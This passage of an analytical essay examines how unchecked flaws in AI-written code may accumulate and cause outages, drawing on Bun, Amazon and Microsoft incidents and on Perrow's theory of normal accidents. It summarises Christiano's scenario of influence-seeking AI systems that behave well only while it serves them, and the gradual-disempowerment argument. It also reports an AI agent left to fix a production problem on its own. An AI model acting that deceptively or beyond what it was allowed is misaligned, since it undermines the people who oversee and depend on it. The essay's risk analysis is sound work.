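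Repairs can introduce new flaws. Bun's notes for version 1.4.2 describe a fault introduced in version 1.4.1 that gave two variables the same name and stopped some programs from loading. If one repair in ten creates a new flaw, removing 100 flaws takes about 111 repairs. If one in two does, it takes 200. Each round of repairs needs review as well.

Bun gives limited support to the common hope that newer models will clean up what older ones left behind. Its new version fixes 128 bugs that were still in the last Zig release, but Rust's automatic memory handling accounts for some of those fixes, and a person wrote the first version of Bun before coding models existed. With the C compiler, each new Claude model built something that earlier ones could not, which is different from repairing their work.

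A newer model could reread old code at little cost, but some flaws would remain. If each sweep of a codebase independently removed a third of the remaining flaws, about the share of past bugs that Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught, three sweeps would reduce 1,000 flaws to about 300. But if the model misses the same two-thirds every time, the second and third sweeps would remove almost no more.

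The newer model also needs a record of what the code was supposed to do. In the billing example, the function, the manual and the test all match, so the model can find the error only if somebody has kept the contract where the model can read it. Researchers can measure the benefit by giving a newer model an older model's code with known flaws, then counting the flaws it removes and the flaws it adds.

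### Tracing what was built on a flaw

A *provenance record* describes where an item came from, including who or what wrote it, its sources and the checks it passed. In the billing example, it would show that the manual came from the function and the test from the manual. A developer would then know that agreement among the three is not evidence that the function is correct. Whoever corrected the function could also find and correct the manual, the test and the revenue analysis.

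A label that only marks work as AI-written is much less useful. The company studied by He and colleagues used one, and by April 2026 it was on about 90% of pull requests, so it hardly narrowed the search for flaws. Elsewhere, labels are often missing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found traces of AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study, but the true share could be higher because AI use doesn't always leave a trace.

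Recording the model's name and version would be more helpful. If a company learns that one version tends to misread rounding clauses, it could search everything that version wrote. The usage logs in the study by He and colleagues could not have been used this way because they did not record which model a developer had used.

A flawed contribution is easy to withdraw on the day it arrives, but after a year other programs may depend on it and customers may have planned around its behaviour. If an AI system produced a manual from a flawed function, and the company kept the instructions it gave the system, the company can correct the function and generate the manual again. It cannot do the same for a decision that managers based on a flawed revenue analysis.

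Records also do not ensure that anyone acts on them. Nearly all of the biomedical papers with invented references remained uncorrected after Topaz's team identified them.

### Checks with different weaknesses

Several checks protect a system better if each can catch what the others miss. Bun's compiler, test suite and AI reviewers all missed the `debug_assert!` fault, which appeared only when people used the finished program. The fuzzer found faults by trying inputs that no developer had thought to test.

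Tests written by other people are another independent check. For the 1.4 release, Bun's developers added 1,517 tests from Node.js, an older program that Bun aims to replace. *Bun 1.4* (Sumner et al., 2026) reports that these tests now run on every change. If Bun's developers have misunderstood how a feature should behave, their own tests may repeat the mistake, but the Node.js tests probably do not.

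All of these checks run the software or read its code, so a billing company could copy every one of them and still wrongly charge 12 cents for a half-hour. It needs at least one check that starts from the contract. A clerk who recalculated ten random charges by hand from the contract would have a 94% chance of finding at least one that is a cent too low.

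## Whether accumulated flaws could cause serious harm

A billing error of one cent does little damage even if it lasts for years. The argument that accumulated flaws could do much worse has six steps:

1. AI systems produce work faster than people and tools can check it.
2. Some flaws therefore stay in the work unnoticed.
3. Later work builds on the flawed work.
4. Many flaws coincide, because the systems that write and check the work share a model.
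5. Hospitals, banks, airlines and governments come to depend on the result.
6. Large failures therefore become possible that nobody can quickly diagnose.

These steps could all happen with ordinary coding assistants, each doing roughly what its user asked. None of them requires an AI system that is hostile or more capable than people.

Large failures that nobody could quickly diagnose were possible long before AI, so the argument matters only if unchecked AI work makes them more frequent, more widespread or longer. A large failure also doesn't require every step in the argument, because one flaw in a widely used program can cause it without spreading into later work or coinciding with another flaw.

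Coinciding flaws are dangerous mainly because they can make a backup fail at the same time as the main system. Suppose a hospital has a booking system and a backup, each of which fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If one AI model wrote both and a tenth of their failures have a common cause, they fail together about once in 27 years.

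### How much of the argument researchers have measured

The evidence is better for the early steps than for the later ones. At one company, He and colleagues found that output outgrew human review. Liu and colleagues found that some of the issues they tracked stayed in the code. Deng and colleagues showed that agents do much worse when they have to build on their own earlier mistakes. But nobody knows how strongly flaws cause further flaws in a large codebase that people also maintain.

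AI models do repeat one another's mistakes on tests, although researchers disagree about how much of this comes from shared blind spots and how much from hard questions. The claim that such mistakes also coincide in the software of hospitals and banks goes beyond this evidence. Failures of widely used systems show that these institutions depend on a few of them, but nobody appears to have measured how much they depend on unchecked AI work. It is conjecture that AI will make large failures more common or harder to diagnose.

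### How Christiano and Kulveit argue for related dangers

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a related argument in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, which describes a slow failure and a sudden one. In the slow failure, AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, while people lose the ability to get what they actually want, such as safety from crime. In the sudden failure, some AI systems might come to seek influence and behave well as long as that served them. Once society depended on automation, a shock such as a war or a natural disaster could set off a chain of automation failures from which people could not recover.

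In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society even if no AI system seeks power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems take over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and as people lose influence in one part of society, they lose it faster in others.

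The three arguments describe different problems at the billing company. With accumulated flaws, the software charges the customer 12 cents when everybody wants it to charge 13. In Christiano's slow failure, the company tells an AI system to reduce complaints, and the system makes complaining harder. In the account by Kulveit and colleagues, the software can charge the right amount every time while the company and its regulators gradually stop needing people. Better error detection would therefore help much more with accumulated flaws than with disempowerment.

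The sudden failure scenario Christiano describes is the closest match to harm from accumulated flaws, because it also involves dependence on automation and failures that spread. Replacing influence-seeking systems with ordinary mistakes makes the scenario more plausible, but it also makes a permanent catastrophe less likely, because bugs don't resist repair as influence-seeking systems might.

### The disputed role of AI in Amazon's outages

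Amazon's shopping site had four serious failures in one week in early March 2026. During one, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for an internal meeting about recent outages. Futurism reports that the note mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes" and listed as a contributing factor "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) says the original note described a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. The Financial Times saw two versions of the note and reported that somebody had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

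Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributes even this outage to a user error, rather than to AI, and says its systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have. It also says the Financial Times has corrected some of its original claims.

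The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The note described a pattern over several months, while Amazon's reply covers outages in a single week. A change that an engineer makes on an AI tool's advice is also AI-assisted, even if the tool wrote no code. But only excerpts of the note are public, and they do not show how many of the earlier incidents involved AI or whether those incidents would have happened without it.

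Even on Amazon's account, the incident shows how an error can propagate. An AI tool gave wrong advice based on an outdated page, and an engineer trusted the advice and took a wrong action. Closer review of AI-written code would not have stopped the error.

A similar dispute arose in February over AWS, Amazon's cloud business. GeekWire describes a Financial Times report that Amazon's AI coding tools had caused at least two AWS outages. A senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem on its own. The Stack reports that Amazon acknowledged a disruption to one service, AWS Cost Explorer, and called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false.

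Surveys in which managers estimate how many outages AI has caused are weaker evidence than either of these cases. The managers may not know whether AI wrote the code that failed, and the companies that commission such surveys often sell monitoring tools, as New Relic does.

### A bug that lay dormant for three months

Microsoft's global outage of 12 November 2026 shows in much more detail how a latent flaw can behave, but it is not evidence that AI causes such flaws. Microsoft called the problem "not related to cyber or AI", according to International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained*, and El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* reports that the company's post-incident report ruled out the use of AI tools.

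The flaw was in a fix that Microsoft began installing in July on its gateway servers, which pass requests from users to services such as Outlook and Teams. Under certain heavy loads, the new code made too many tasks wait for the same resource, until the server stopped responding. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains that load tests missed the bug because Microsoft's labs focused on machines with fewer processor cores, and the bug was worse on newer machines with more. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

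Two routine events exposed the bug. An unrelated problem had put nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity out of service, and Teams traffic had moved automatically to the gateway that also handled Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Suppose that 100 servers normally run at 60% of capacity and freeze above 85%. Losing 14 servers raises the load on the others to 70%. Extra traffic equal to the full capacity of 15 servers would raise the load on all 100 to 75%. Either event alone leaves the servers below 85%, but together they raise the load to 87%, and servers start to freeze. Once ten have frozen, the load on the remaining 76 reaches 99%.

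These numbers are invented, but the real failure followed the same pattern. As servers froze, Microsoft's systems sent their traffic to healthy ones, which then froze too. Barriers between parts of the gateway should have contained the damage but failed because of a separate issue. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, according to Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*.

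The bug's age made the outage longer. Engineers often look first at recent changes. Day reports in *Microsoft bug undetected in data centres since July triggered global outage* that undoing recent updates had no effect. Microsoft took about 15 hours after the Teams traffic moved to realise it had a large problem, and another 15 to begin installing a remedy. Restarting servers did not help either, because waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. In the example, all 86 available servers would still be at 87% after a restart, so the outage could end only if Microsoft removed the bug, cut the traffic or added capacity. Engineers eventually wrote an update to restore the old code, which they installed on large blocks of servers at a time.

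More AI-written changes could make such a search much harder, but only if engineers cannot reproduce the failure. If a team makes 1,000 changes a month, a three-month-old bug could have come from any of about 3,000 changes. Engineers who can reproduce the failure can find the faulty change by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 12 tests. With eight times as many changes, or 24,000, it takes about 15. Engineers who cannot reproduce it have to work out which of the 24,000 might matter. Microsoft's labs had not reproduced the conditions that triggered its bug.

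Exchange Online was down for almost 24 hours, which caused serious harm, but people could recover from it. International Business Times reports that the outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, doctors' practices and community health services. Some hospitals cancelled operations, and urgent referrals were disrupted, including those for suspected or known cancer. The Anderson Economic Group estimated the losses at about $7 billion. Microsoft found no permanently lost business messages and restored its services by 14 November.

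### Six failures in a week

Microsoft's outage was one of six that drew attention within a week. On 13 November, a failure in the US air traffic network led the Federal Aviation Administration to stop departures nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency then also had failures. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) quotes T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, as saying that coincidence was "statistically improbable" and that the failures pointed to a shared cause, such as a vendor, an update or AI.

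Whether six failures in a week are surprising depends on how many are normal. If failures of this size occur independently at an average of two a week, 58% of years will have at least one week with six or more. If the average is one a week, only 3% of years will. *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the research chief of Downdetector, which collects users' reports of outages, saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) also considers the outages probably unconnected, though the weaknesses they exposed may be connected.

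AI could have contributed to the outages without writing any faulty code. Senator Mark Warner argued that AI now finds security holes so quickly that companies and agencies have to patch many systems at once. In the earlier arithmetic, this rush would increase the number of changes and probably lower the detection rate, because each patch gets less testing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also attributed the outages to institutions patching and upgrading old systems, though he did not cite AI as the reason for that work in the remarks the newspaper reports.

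The known causes give this explanation only limited support. Microsoft's bug did come from a fix, but the company had not said what the fix was for, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). The FAA's trouble followed a router replacement, and the NSA's occurred during scheduled maintenance. Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an unspecified internal update. None of these statements mentions a security hole that AI had found.

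The FAA case also shows that failures can be slow to diagnose even when AI isn't involved. Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, said the agency's new AI tool had played no role. Four days after the ground stop, he still could not give a root cause.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation of such failures in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, and the backup supply was blocked by closed valves. A relief valve then opened as intended but stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators did not realise that the reactor was losing water. They reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

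Perrow classified systems by two properties. A system has *complex interactions* if its parts can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It is *tightly coupled* if a disturbance passes quickly from one part to the next, with little slack or time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a cancelled lecture rarely disrupts the rest of the campus. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly simple ways. In a system with both properties, such as a nuclear plant, Perrow expected small failures to eventually combine into a large one. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

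In Perrow's theory, safety devices can make matters worse because each one adds parts that can interact. Microsoft's outage fits this well. According to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage*, the company keeps two independent gateway systems of different kinds so that many services can switch from one to the other during trouble. Teams recovered early by switching away from the faulty gateway. But an earlier switch to that gateway, also meant to keep Teams running, had helped overload it. Automatic rerouting, which normally protects users, then spread the failure.

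Accumulated flaws can cause failures in combination, and the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of flaws. In the earlier arithmetic, the careful team had 200 latent flaws, which form 19,900 pairs. The hurried team had 1,050, about five times as many, which form about 551,000 pairs. Almost all of these pairs are harmless because the two flaws never interact. But if a given pair is equally likely to cause trouble for both teams, the hurried team can expect about 28 times as many failures that need two flaws.

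The theory is hard to test, because researchers have no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling and may classify a system differently once it has failed. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers also found that aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres ran complex, tightly coupled operations with few serious accidents, which seemed to contradict the theory. The researchers credited constant training, overlapping responsibilities and a willingness to let the people closest to a problem make decisions, all of which depend on people who understand the system.

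### When nobody understands the system

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the most important product of programming is the programmers' knowledge of why the program has its present form, how it relates to the work it supports and which changes would fit. Naur thought documents could not fully replace this knowledge. A program may keep running after its team has left, but newcomers will struggle to change it well.

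A team that accepts AI-written code without working through it may never acquire this knowledge. At the billing company, a developer who had once discussed rounding with the contracts department might recognise a 12-cent charge as an error, but someone who knows the system only through its code, manual and tests has no reason to. Amazon's outdated wiki illustrates the same weakness, because a written record stays the same when the system changes unless someone updates it.

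Automation can also leave people unprepared for emergencies. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators of automated plants have to take over when something unusual happens, but get little daily practice in doing so. If AI agents handle all routine faults in a company's software, its engineers will work on the system mainly during failures that the agents could not fix.

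The cost of lost knowledge is easy to overlook. Suppose keeping a few engineers familiar with a system costs $1 million a year, and a major outage happens once every five years and costs $500,000 an hour. The outage lasts five hours with these engineers and 20 without them. They save $7.5 million per outage, or $1.5 million a year on average, so they are worth their cost. But in the four years out of five without an outage, a manager would see the $1 million expense and no savings from it.

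This harm is plausible, but researchers have not measured it in AI-written systems. Roytburg notes that Amazon laid off about 30,000 corporate workers between October 2025 and January 2026, but no public evidence shows that the people who left would have prevented the March outages. AI systems can also help people understand unfamiliar code and search through records of a failure. That help is less dependable if the AI system fails in the same outage. Microsoft's outage, for example, interrupted its AI assistant, Copilot, as well as email.

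### Reasons to expect less harm

Software written by people has always contained latent flaws, and the best-documented failure discussed here apparently did not involve AI. So the harm that flaws in AI-written code could do, in a hospital for example, should be compared with the harm from software that people would have written instead. Patel and colleagues made such a comparison and found that agent-written code was only somewhat worse as a starting point for later changes. The argument for serious harm therefore depends less on AI code being unusually bad than on there being much more of it, with less review and more shared mistakes.

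Failures also prompt repairs. Amazon updated its internal guidance after the wiki incident, and its cloud business began requiring peer review for production access after the Cost Explorer disruption. Microsoft plans to divide its gateway into smaller failure zones and change how traffic moves when servers fail, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft reveals how a hidden software defect spiraled*. These changes are more valuable than fixing one bug because they loosen the coupling and would limit the damage from undiscovered bugs.

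But an organisation learns from a failure only after the harm has occurred, and it learns mostly about the flaws that the failure exposed. The issue that disabled Microsoft's barriers caused damage only when another bug made those barriers necessary. Repairs can also introduce flaws, as the July fix did. And learning from failure works only if the failures are small enough to recover from, which is why Christiano's scenario is so much worse than an outage.

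Critical sectors check their most dangerous systems more thoroughly. Aviation regulators demand the most evidence for software whose failure could bring down an aircraft. Such systems can also fail safely. The FAA's ground stop disrupted thousands of flights, but it kept more aircraft from taking off while the network was unstable. These protections are strongest for equipment that everyone recognises as critical. Patients were affected when the British health services lost email and other office software, which few people would have certified as strictly as a heart monitor.

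Better models could reduce the risk by making fewer mistakes, catching more of them and speeding up repairs. The hurried team lets 105 flaws through each month. If better models cut its flaw rate from 5% to 1% and raised its detection rate from 30% to 80%, only six would get through, or 60 if the team made ten times as many changes. But if the team trusted the new models so much that its detection rate fell back to 30% at that higher volume, 210 flaws would get through each month, twice as many as before the models improved.
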